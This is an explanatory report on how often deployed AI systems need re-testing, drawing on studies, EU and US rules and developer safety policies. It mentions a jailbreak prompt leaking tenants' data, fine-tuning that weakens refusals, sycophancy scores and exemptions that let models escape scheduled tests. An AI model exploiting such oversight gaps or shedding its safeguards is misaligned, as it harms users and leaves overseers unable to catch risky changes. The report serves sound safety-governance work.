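# How often to re-evaluate deployed AI systems, by risk and rate of change

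## What re-evaluation is and why earlier results go out of date

Re-evaluation means testing a deployed AI system again to find out whether earlier conclusions about its abilities, behaviour and safeguards still hold. Developers test a system before release to decide whether to release it. Afterwards, engineers update the model, rewrite its instructions and connect it to new software, and customers use it in ways that nobody tested. Eventually the system or its circumstances change so much that the earlier results no longer apply, and somebody has to decide when that has happened and how much of the testing to repeat. How often to re-evaluate depends mainly on how much harm a failure could do and how fast the system changes.

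### What one evaluation establishes

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of the performance, capabilities, weaknesses or likely effects of an AI model or system. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for tests both before and after deployment. A test result applies to something narrower than a named product. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a result by five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For an assistant that drafts legal memos, the object might be one build of the model joined to one version of a legal database. The population might be all requests that meet a written rule, the conditions a particular prompt and review procedure, the outcome a serious defect in the final memo, and the period the next six months. If somebody swaps the database, applying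 the old result to the new arrangement assumes that the swap makes no difference. That assumption needs its own evidence, even if the product name stays the same.

Many published tests omit information a reader needs to judge their age. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Of those with full text available, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Among full-text papers on "reasoning" models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on or off. These figures cover academic papers, so they don't measure how well companies keep their own safety records.

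A good deal of confusion about what needs retesting comes from the words "model" and "system". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that the definitions often blur the boundary. In their own proposal, the model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that training adjusts. The system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For testing purposes the components that matter most are these:

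- the prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives
- the tools it can use and the permissions it holds
- its safeguards, which are protective measures against harm, such as a filter that blocks certain requests
- the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act in several steps

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of data. An AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps, will normally be a system and not just a model. The AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help service for the EU's AI law, says this is because an agent usually has some form of interface. So a company can keep the same model for a year and still change the system every week.

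### When the system changes

Suppose a pharmacy chain tests an assistant that can look up orders and finds it reliable. Two months later, an engineer lets it cancel orders too. The model and prompt are the same, but the assistant can now wrongly cancel someone's insulin order, a mistake the earlier test could not have revealed.

Updating a model's weights can affect tasks the update wasn't meant to change. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of an EU-hosted course on secure AI systems, describes "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new task overwrites part of what a model learned for earlier tasks and makes it worse at them. A developer who tests only the new task will miss this. Stored memory, tool rules and workflows can also alter behaviour while the weights stay fixed, so *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026),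 a survey of systems that take part in their own improvement, recommends testing the exact configuration that will go into service, including these components.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the effect of the scaffold directly. It tested six leading models of February 2026 on four safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), first by sending the questions straight to the model and then by sending them through three different scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, "map-reduce", splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points. Some individual models' scores changed much more than the averages. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered the score of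 Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

Part of this is probably a measurement artefact. The scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions can by itself shift a safety score by 5 to 20 points. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that map-reduce made any model more dangerous. But a tester could not have predicted either model's new score from its old one or from the average effect, and a company that changes a scaffold and keeps the old result is roughly relying on such a prediction.

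An evaluation can go out of date when a model is given more computing power per answer, a change that is easy to overlook because it may take only a new spending limit. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran models on cybersecurity tasks with increasing allowances of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could complete tasks that take about 4 hours. Extra computing power does not help everywhere. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's score stopped improving within its usual allowance. But where a model can check its own work, a test at a low token limit may be a poor guide to what the same model can do at a high one.

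### When the system stays the same

Suppose a housing association runs an assistant that books repairs. In January, testers try every trick they know to extract tenants' personal details, and none works. Nobody changes the system afterwards. In June, somebody posts a new prompt on a forum, and people who copy it start getting other tenants' addresses. The January result was correct at the time but is now out of date, because it covered only the tricks the testers knew.

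Attackers are only one reason that test results go out of date. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists several others: the data that reach a system shift over time, users adapt to its outputs, and people use it in ways its makers never planned. A test can also go out of date because testers have found a better one. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, reports each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, changed its testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random noise. Most of the new figures,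 including GPT-5's, lie within the old margins of error, but the GPT-4 figure falls just below its old range of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

When people score a system, a change of reviewers can look like a change in the system. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) tracked an agent that conducts live job interviews by video, using reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. The raw scores showed no improvement, but a stricter reviewer had joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) lower than the existing reviewer. After correcting for this, they found that the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

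Their data also show how hard it can be to tell a changed system from changed surroundings. Most of the measured movement in reliability happened between the dates when the firm logged new versions. Zhang and Esposito cannot separate three possible explanations: the firm may have changed something it did not log, the supplier may have altered the model without renaming it, or the mix of candidates may have changed. From the size of the unexplained movement, they estimate that after about five weeks without testing, the firm could no longer have told whether a change as large as its biggest logged one had taken place.

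The five-week estimate is useful as an order of magnitude but too uncertain to serve as a rule. The uncertainty runs from 1 to 21 weeks, and most of the unexplained movement came in a single jump in late May. A firm should see less unexplained movement if it logs every setting and its supplier sells fixed, dated versions.

### Who can act, and what testing costs

The developer, the company that trains the model, knows what it has changed and can rerun its tests before releasing a new version, but it usually cannot see what happens inside a particular hospital or law firm. The deployer, the business that builds the model into its own product or work, can see its own users and failures but may never hear that the underlying model has changed. Reynolds argues that deployers need notice of changes to the model, its safety layers and its interface, and enough detail to hold the tested configuration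 fixed. A regulator can compel both testing and disclosure, and the law already sets some minimum duties. Outside evaluators can test for developers or deployers, but they cannot tell from a public product label which build they are testing.

Legal responsibility can depend on who changed which part of a system. Sun and colleagues cite the Chinese case of AlienChat, in which a court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had drawn out the behaviour. On that reasoning, a deployer who rewrites a prompt takes on some responsibility for the resulting behaviour, including responsibility for testing it.

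None of this would be difficult if tests were free. A full evaluation takes money and expert time, and it delays a release for as long as it runs. Some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks yielded only after a model had spent up to 50 million tokens, and AISI warns that the most informative evaluations may be expensive. Against that stands the harm that an undetected failure does until somebody finds it. In the interview agent, the estimated rate of critical failures, such as a dropped session or sound badly out of step with the picture, rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May. In between came a large update that had improved the agent's overall score. The firm ran at least 32,000 interviews a week, so at the peak the rise would mean something like 1,100 more spoiled interviews every week. (Some of these may have been faults in the recording and not in the interview.)

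Zhang and Esposito weigh the two costs in a simple model. The best gap between tests gets shorter as the system drifts faster or failures cost more, and longer as tests cost more. Testing without pause makes sense only in the limit where tests cost nothing or the system drifts infinitely fast. They add a condition that is easy to forget: a test has no value to a firm that would do the same thing whatever the result. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, express the decision itself as a threshold. An operator should take a decision $D$, such as keeping a system in service, only if

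$$\mathrm{Conf}(D \mid E) > \tau(D),$$

where $\mathrm{Conf}(D \mid E)$ is the confidence in the decision that the evidence $E$ supports, and $\tau(D)$ is a bar that rises with the stakes. Evidence that has aged lowers the left-hand side. Srivastava and Sah give no numbers for the right-hand side; they ask only that the operator fix the bar beforehand.

Setting a timetable requires a few more terms. A full evaluation is the complete set of tests and analysis used to decide whether to deploy a system. The baseline version is the last version to pass a full evaluation, and testers compare later versions against it. A short test is a small, mostly automated set of tests that shows whether a change calls for a full evaluation. A risk tier is a group of systems whose failure could do a similar amount of harm, and it determines how closely they are checked. The interval is the longest time allowed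 between two full evaluations. A trigger is an event, such as a new tool or an incident, that requires a test before the interval ends. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for documenting evaluations, includes an entry for triggers fixed in advance, such as shifts in performance and changes to the model or system. A material change is one large enough to require a new assessment under a given rule, so whether an edit is material depends on the rule.

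Setting a schedule starts with the minimums that law and company policy impose, since no calculation can justify testing less often than those. Next, the developer or deployer records every change and uses the record to estimate how fast the system is changing. It then assigns the system a risk tier, considering how well risk scores have identified real failures in other fields of inspection. The tier and the rate of change determine how often to test. Some changes can't wait for the next scheduled test, so the schedule also needs triggers for earlier ones. Each test must be large enough to detect the failure it is meant to find. The last step is to add random checks, which are full evaluations of systems chosen by lot, regardless of tier. These guard against honest mistakes in the tiers and against developers who avoid testing by calling a change minor or a system low-risk.

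## Minimum intervals and triggers in law and company policy

Few rules yet set how often anyone must re-evaluate a deployed AI system, and the most detailed ones bind only the developers of the most capable models. A housing association with a repairs assistant will probably find no deadline that applies to it in these rules. The association still depends on the rules, because its assistant may well use a model from a developer whose testing they govern.

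Some of these rules are not yet in force. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into products, separately from high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The rules on general-purpose models already apply, and the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation moved the deadline for most systems on the Act's main high-risk list (Annex III) to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, according to Mills's earlier article, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The delay left the duties largely unchanged. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk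 systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only gave itself more time. In the United States, California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could do harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to meet these duties, but doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They drafted the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies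 would have to meet these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, a provider runs short tests, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. The provider chooses these points and justifies them in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages risk. They can be dates, amounts of training or stages of development. They can also be changes in who may use the model, how much computing power it gets per answer or what its tools let it do. If the short tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident raise concerns, the provider assesses the model in more depth or starts a full evaluation.

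A full evaluation under the Code has four steps. The provider identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so it need not rerun every test. The provider gives the AI Office the result in a Model Report, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

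Measure 7.6 sets the conditions for repeating all this. A provider must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. The Code gives these examples:

- a condition that the provider had itself named in advance as one that would undo the justification
- a material change in the model's abilities, its tendencies or what its surroundings let it do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
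- a material change in how people use the model or in the systems built on it
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- evidence that the old tests were a poor guide to real use, or a material improvement in testing methods

These cover most of the ways a result can go out of date, including some in which the model does not change. Although the Code applies to models, not systems, it says that providers should also consider the software and computing power that people will foreseeably combine with the model.

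A provider that deliberately makes a material change to a model must finish the new evaluation and the updated report before customers get the change. When something else triggers the re-evaluation, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. For most risks and methods, the Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days. A provider may therefore have to wait about a month to release a change it judges material, but could release it the same day if it judged it immaterial, which gives it an incentive to judge leniently.

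The calendar rule covers only a provider's most capable models on the market. The provider must send the AI Office an updated report on these models at least every six months, based on a full evaluation. Suppose a provider launches its best model on 1 March and wants to add web browsing. It judges the change material, spends May testing and releases the tool with an updated report on 1 June. The next report is due by 1 December. If a competitor's similar model helps someone break into a power company in August, the provider may have to update its report sooner.

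Three exemptions weaken the six-month rule. A provider can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and surroundings have not changed since the last report, if the provider will launch a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the provider has identified. The exemption for an unchanged model is the most questionable. Scheduled tests are useful partly because they can catch what nobody has noticed, such as a new way to get past the safeguards, and this exemption removes them when no recorded change would prompt a test either. An older model can also lose its scheduled tests once it is no longer among the provider's most capable, however many customers still use it. The change triggers still apply in both cases, but they depend on the provider noticing something.

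Under Measure 1.3, a provider must also review its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that staff are following it. Samwald and colleagues define this review as covering the provider's procedures and how well it has followed them. The review can reveal that a company skipped a test, but it does not test any model.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

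Many new versions differ little from a model the provider has already evaluated, so Appendix 2 of the Code lets the provider compare a new model with a "safe reference model" rather than repeat a month of work. A reference model must normally have passed a full evaluation, and the AI Office must have its report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without having passed such an evaluation. In either case, the provider must know enough about how the reference model works and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

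The new model must then meet three conditions for each risk. First, the provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Second, it must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, within a negligible margin of error, though the provider may disregard a small gain that does not materially raise the risk. Third, no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards may foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous. Where measurements are uncertain, the provider must leave a wide enough safety margin.

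Suppose a company fine-tunes a fully evaluated model to write better marketing copy. If the new version scores the same on biology and hacking questions and the company has not changed its safeguards, it probably qualifies. But the fine-tuning may also have made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The benchmark scores may not reveal this, and the condition about "known" differences helps only if somebody has checked. The company should therefore run a short test of the safeguards alongside the ability benchmarks.

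On a plain reading, the requirement for a fully evaluated reference also prevents a provider from approving a long series of small increases in risk by comparing each version only with the one before. Each version has to match a model that passed a full evaluation, the baseline version, or one that predates the Code. If a reference model later loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped.

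### California, New York and high-risk systems in the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether a change qualifies.

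SB 53 also has a quarterly rule for models that a developer uses internally, possibly long before any release. Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. It can follow another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. Because the developer only has to summarise assessments, it has little to send if it made no new ones that quarter. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow SB 53 closely, has the same quarterly summaries, yearly framework reviews and company-defined threshold for substantial modification.

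The EU's high-risk rules will apply to many more firms, including some that have never trained a model. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the makers of the job-interview agent described earlier began using it to decide on promotions, they would probably have to repeat the assessment because the agent's purpose would have changed, but they probably wouldn't have to for a planned adjustment to how it times its questions.

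Changes planned in advance do not require a new assessment if the original one covered them, even in systems that keep learning after release. Medical device regulators allow a similar arrangement. The Act sets no general interval for repeating the assessment. Certificates from outside bodies last at most four years for systems on the Annex III list and five for AI in already regulated products such as machinery. But most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems and have no certificate to renew, so they could go indefinitely without a new assessment if they never substantially modified the system, though they would still have to monitor it in use.

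Mills notes that a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or repurposes a third-party system for a high-risk use. For example, a recruiter who adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants would have to assess the result and then watch for further modifications.

### How Anthropic's interval changed

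Anthropic has publicly revised its testing interval more than once, so its policy is a good record of the problems with a fixed timetable. The 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and at least every three months. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both raises it fourfold.

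A compute trigger adjusts itself to the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the time between fourfold increases, in months, is

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln 4}{\ln g}.$$

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth to illustrate a normal year and 81-fold growth to illustrate double that pace. At ninefold growth, the trigger would be met about every 7.6 months, so a three-month or six-month limit would usually apply first. At 81-fold growth, it would be met every 3.8 months, sooner than a six-month limit, without anyone having to revise the policy.

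In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the calendar limit from three months to six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training, and kept the fourfold compute trigger. It said the three-month limit had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) adds that the latest round had finished three days late, and that the extra days had allowed better "elicitation", which means drawing out everything a model can do. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. A rushed test that misses an ability can be worse than a late one, because it gives false reassurance. Still, doubling the interval is a large change to make in response to a three-day delay, and Anthropic published no comparison of tests done at three months and at six. It could also have kept a short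 test every three months and added a thorough one every six.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in effect since July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports. Anthropic also promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The section on timing no longer mentions effective compute, so the timing is no longer tied automatically to the pace of progress. Anthropic's policy page (2026), last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current.

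The new rule sets a date for a Risk Report. The report must present evaluation results for each model it covers, but the policy does not expressly require Anthropic to run the evaluations again. A report describes the company's models on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away, so readers may have to rely on information that is seven months old.

Outside review takes longer still. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models had been low, but disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it in July.

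### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two other companies

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy both the EU Code and SB 53. It follows the Code's structure closely, but nearly all the differences in wording favour the company. The Code requires an updated report every six months unless an exemption applies, while OpenAI commits only to "determine whether to update" its report that often. The Code exempts a model if its capabilities, tendencies and surroundings have not changed, while OpenAI requires only that its capabilities have not *materially* changed. The Code also requires short tests at trigger points, which OpenAI says it "may from time to time" conduct. The document is a public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the Code, and the full version may be stricter. A customer who has only the summary cannot be sure that a new evaluation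 takes place every six months.

OpenAI also says it treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better scaffolds and elicitation may later reveal more. This is a sensible reason to retest an unaltered model, and it fits poorly with an exemption for models whose capabilities seem unchanged.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets no fixed interval between full evaluations. The company carries out a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new leading model outside Google, except in some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After each later round of training, it checks whether the model's capabilities have changed materially, using facts such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. Sometimes it also runs a light version of its tests for dangerous abilities. It repeats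 the full assessment only if the model has gained meaningful abilities or performance and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

Waiting for a noticeable gain in capability before re-evaluating is risky because the gain may go unnoticed. General benchmarks may hardly change while a particular dangerous ability improves. A new tool or, as in AISI's experiments, a larger compute allowance can make a model more capable without triggering the check that follows training. An update can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable, for instance by weakening its refusals. Monitoring after release might reveal this, but only once people were already using the weakened version.

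Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds somewhat below the capability levels that worry it, so that a warning should come before a model reaches a dangerous level between assessments. It may also test more often, or move the thresholds, if progress is so fast that this buffer no longer suffices. Of the three companies' current policies, only this one explicitly ties the frequency of testing to the rate of progress, though it does not commit to any particular frequency. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the policy, finds that the policy still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

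Other developers have set regular intervals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks. One of them, Microsoft, promised in February 2025 to check its most advanced models for signs of dangerous abilities at least every six months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Naver, a South Korean internet company, set a goal in 2024 of evaluating its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. Microsoft's check is a short test that can lead to a deeper one, so it can be frequent without being very expensive.

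### The minimums side by side

| Rule | Fixed interval | Change trigger | Exemptions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, in force) | Updated Model Report every 6 months for the most capable models; framework review every 12 months | Justification "materially undermined"; short tests at chosen trigger points | Model unchanged; more capable model due in less than a month; model "similarly safe or safer" | Provider, which reports to the AI Office |
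| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Summary of internal-use assessments every 3 months; framework review every year | New or "substantially modified" model | California accepts another reasonable schedule on written notice | Developer, under its own definition |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | None in general; outside certificates expire after 4 or 5 years | "Substantial modification" | Changes planned in the original assessment | Provider, with an outside body for some systems |
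| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Significantly more capable public model; significantly riskier internal model | None for the interval | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Decision every 6 months on whether to update the report | Basis for accepting risk "materially undermined" | As in the EU Code, but with looser wording | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | None for models; framework review every year | Material gain in capability that could undermine the case for accepting risk | Some low-risk external releases | Google DeepMind |

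Combined, the strictest rules require a leading developer that has signed the Code to run a full evaluation before every material change reaches customers, another whenever six months have passed without one, and short tests in between. To meet the state laws as well, the developer mostly has to submit summaries and review the framework. A signatory's own policy can add to these duties but not remove them.

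Deployers get much less guidance. Until December 2027, these rules give them no fixed date for retesting. After that, the high-risk rules will mainly require them to monitor their systems and to recognise when their own modifications have made them providers. They can't simply adopt the six-month figure, because the Code sets it for a few very capable models and catastrophic risks.

### The case for flexibility

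Companies have reasonable arguments against detailed rules. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that specific methods went out of date as research advanced. A rule that named the tests could force a company to keep running a bad one. Google DeepMind argues that the science of risk assessment is still developing, that some subjective judgement is unavoidable, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk. The Code partly accommodates these arguments by letting providers reuse assessments that remain appropriate.

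But these are mostly arguments for flexibility about which tests to run, and a company can improve its tests every month while keeping a fixed date for the next full evaluation. Only Anthropic's complaint about rushed work is directly about the interval. It justifies allowing enough time for a thorough evaluation, and perhaps a short extension when a better test is nearly ready, but not leaving the date open.

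Flexibility also makes companies harder to compare. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge whether their arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it plans to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. A reviewer can easily check whether a report came out within six months, but checking whether a model was "significantly more capable" than its predecessors is much harder and requires a record of what changed.

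## Recording changes and estimating how fast a system is changing

A change record is a dated list of every change to a system since its baseline version, the last one to pass a full evaluation. Testers use it to decide which earlier results still apply. It also shows how many changes the system goes through in a year. A company that also knows how often its changes go wrong can estimate how many serious failures to expect.

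Without a complete record, testers may be unable to tell why a result has changed, as Zhang and Esposito found with the job-interview agent.

### What to write down

| Part of the system | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version, not just the product name |
| Fine-tuning data | The version, source and size of the dataset, and the training settings |
| System prompt | The full text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds to it |
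| Tools and permissions | Each tool, and what the system may read, change, buy or delete without approval |
| Scaffold | The version of the code, and how it splits up tasks and stores memory |
| Computing power per answer | Token limits, reasoning settings and number of attempts |
| Safeguards | Each filter, its settings and the requests it should block |
| Serving software | The programs and chips that run the model, and how they store data and route requests |
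| Outside suppliers | Their notices of changes, and the results of regular checks for changes they did not announce |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a standard form on which signatories of the EU Code already keep up-to-date details of their models, including technical specifications and datasets. The form covers only the model, so deployers have to record their own prompts, tools and permissions.

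Each entry should also give the time of the change, the share of users it reached, the tests run beforehand and the way to undo it. For the pharmacy assistant described earlier, an entry might read: "10 June, 14:00. Assistant can now cancel orders. Live for 10% of customers. Short test of 200 conversations, no wrong cancellations. To undo, withdraw the permission."

### What published changelogs show

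Developers can update their models many times between major releases. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, analysed 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025, or about 21 per developer per year. According to its article *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk, and only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

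The 61.1% are updates that might raise risk because they add features, improve abilities or bring a model to more people. The article's examples include the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. The figure is therefore roughly the share of updates worth checking, and the share that did any harm is presumably far smaller. The Future Society also compared updated models with their first releases and found average accuracy gains of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning, so updates alone can evidently make a model considerably more capable.

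### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two models, LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, on school maths problems, sentences labelled by sentiment, and computer code. Afterwards, attempts to get harmful answers from the models succeeded more often, and more often still if the fine-tuning data included some harmful examples.

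*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises researchers' explanations for why further training can weaken a model's safety training. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of an answer and on a small portion of the weights, so further training can easily disturb it. The model may also revert towards its earlier behaviour because its original training used much more text.

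Reading through new training data may not reveal that it will make a model less safe. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers selected harmless examples that the model represented internally in a similar way to harmful ones. Training on those examples made the model less safe. The paper also cites Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause misbehaviour well outside that task.

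Further fine-tuning doesn't necessarily repair the damage done by earlier fine-tuning. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that, after narrow fine-tuning, called an ordinary picture a skydiving scene. A judge model scored this answer 95 for misalignment. After further training on harmless data, the model's answer was judgmental and full of stereotypes, and scored 55.

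These results are better evidence that side effects exist than of how large they are in current systems, because LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B are small models from 2023 and the skydiving case is a single example.

### Scaffolds

Changing a model's scaffold can change its performance even when its weights stay the same. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, solved 33% of the problems on a programming benchmark with a basic scaffold and 62.2% with one designed to get the most out of it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 simulated customer-service tasks, changing only the scaffold. GPT-4o's score moved by as much as four tasks out of 15 (0.267), but chance alone could move a score by about two tasks, so an experiment this small can't measure the scaffold's effect precisely.

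Evidence is mixed on whether models keep the same ranking when the scaffold changes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings on the same tasks agreed across scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the low figure is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577). *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* mentions a larger comparison of 33 scaffolds by Ndzomga (2026), in which the ranking stayed stable but the models' actual scores became harder to predict. This disagreement matters less for re-evaluation than for choosing between models, because a company that has promised to keep errors below some limit needs the actual score, and neither study suggests that the old score will still hold after a scaffold change.

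An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that a new scaffold may change which tasks a system solves while leaving its total about the same. A repairs assistant could get better at booking plumbers and worse at recognising gas leaks without its overall score changing. In the safety experiments described earlier, Gringras found that the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results and the choice of benchmark 15.1%, even though individual models' scores shifted by more than 16 points. Gringras also rescored some answers with a simple keyword search, which would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. The record should therefore include the scoring method as well as the score.

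### Serving software and silent changes

Most deployers rent a model and reach it through an endpoint, an internet address at which one supplier runs one model. The supplier can change what runs there without changing the name. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists possible changes, including new weights, different chips, altered routing and quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money.

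Deployers can detect many of these changes from outside. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They requested one token in reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, so the researchers looked for large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

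Suppliers changed their endpoints at very different rates. Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four suppliers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

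Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They used prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model alters which one it favours. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. At one of them, the supplier confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model. The study was short and covered mostly cheap endpoints, so the rate for a typical supplier could easily be lower. For planning, one or two silent changes a year is a reasonable first guess.

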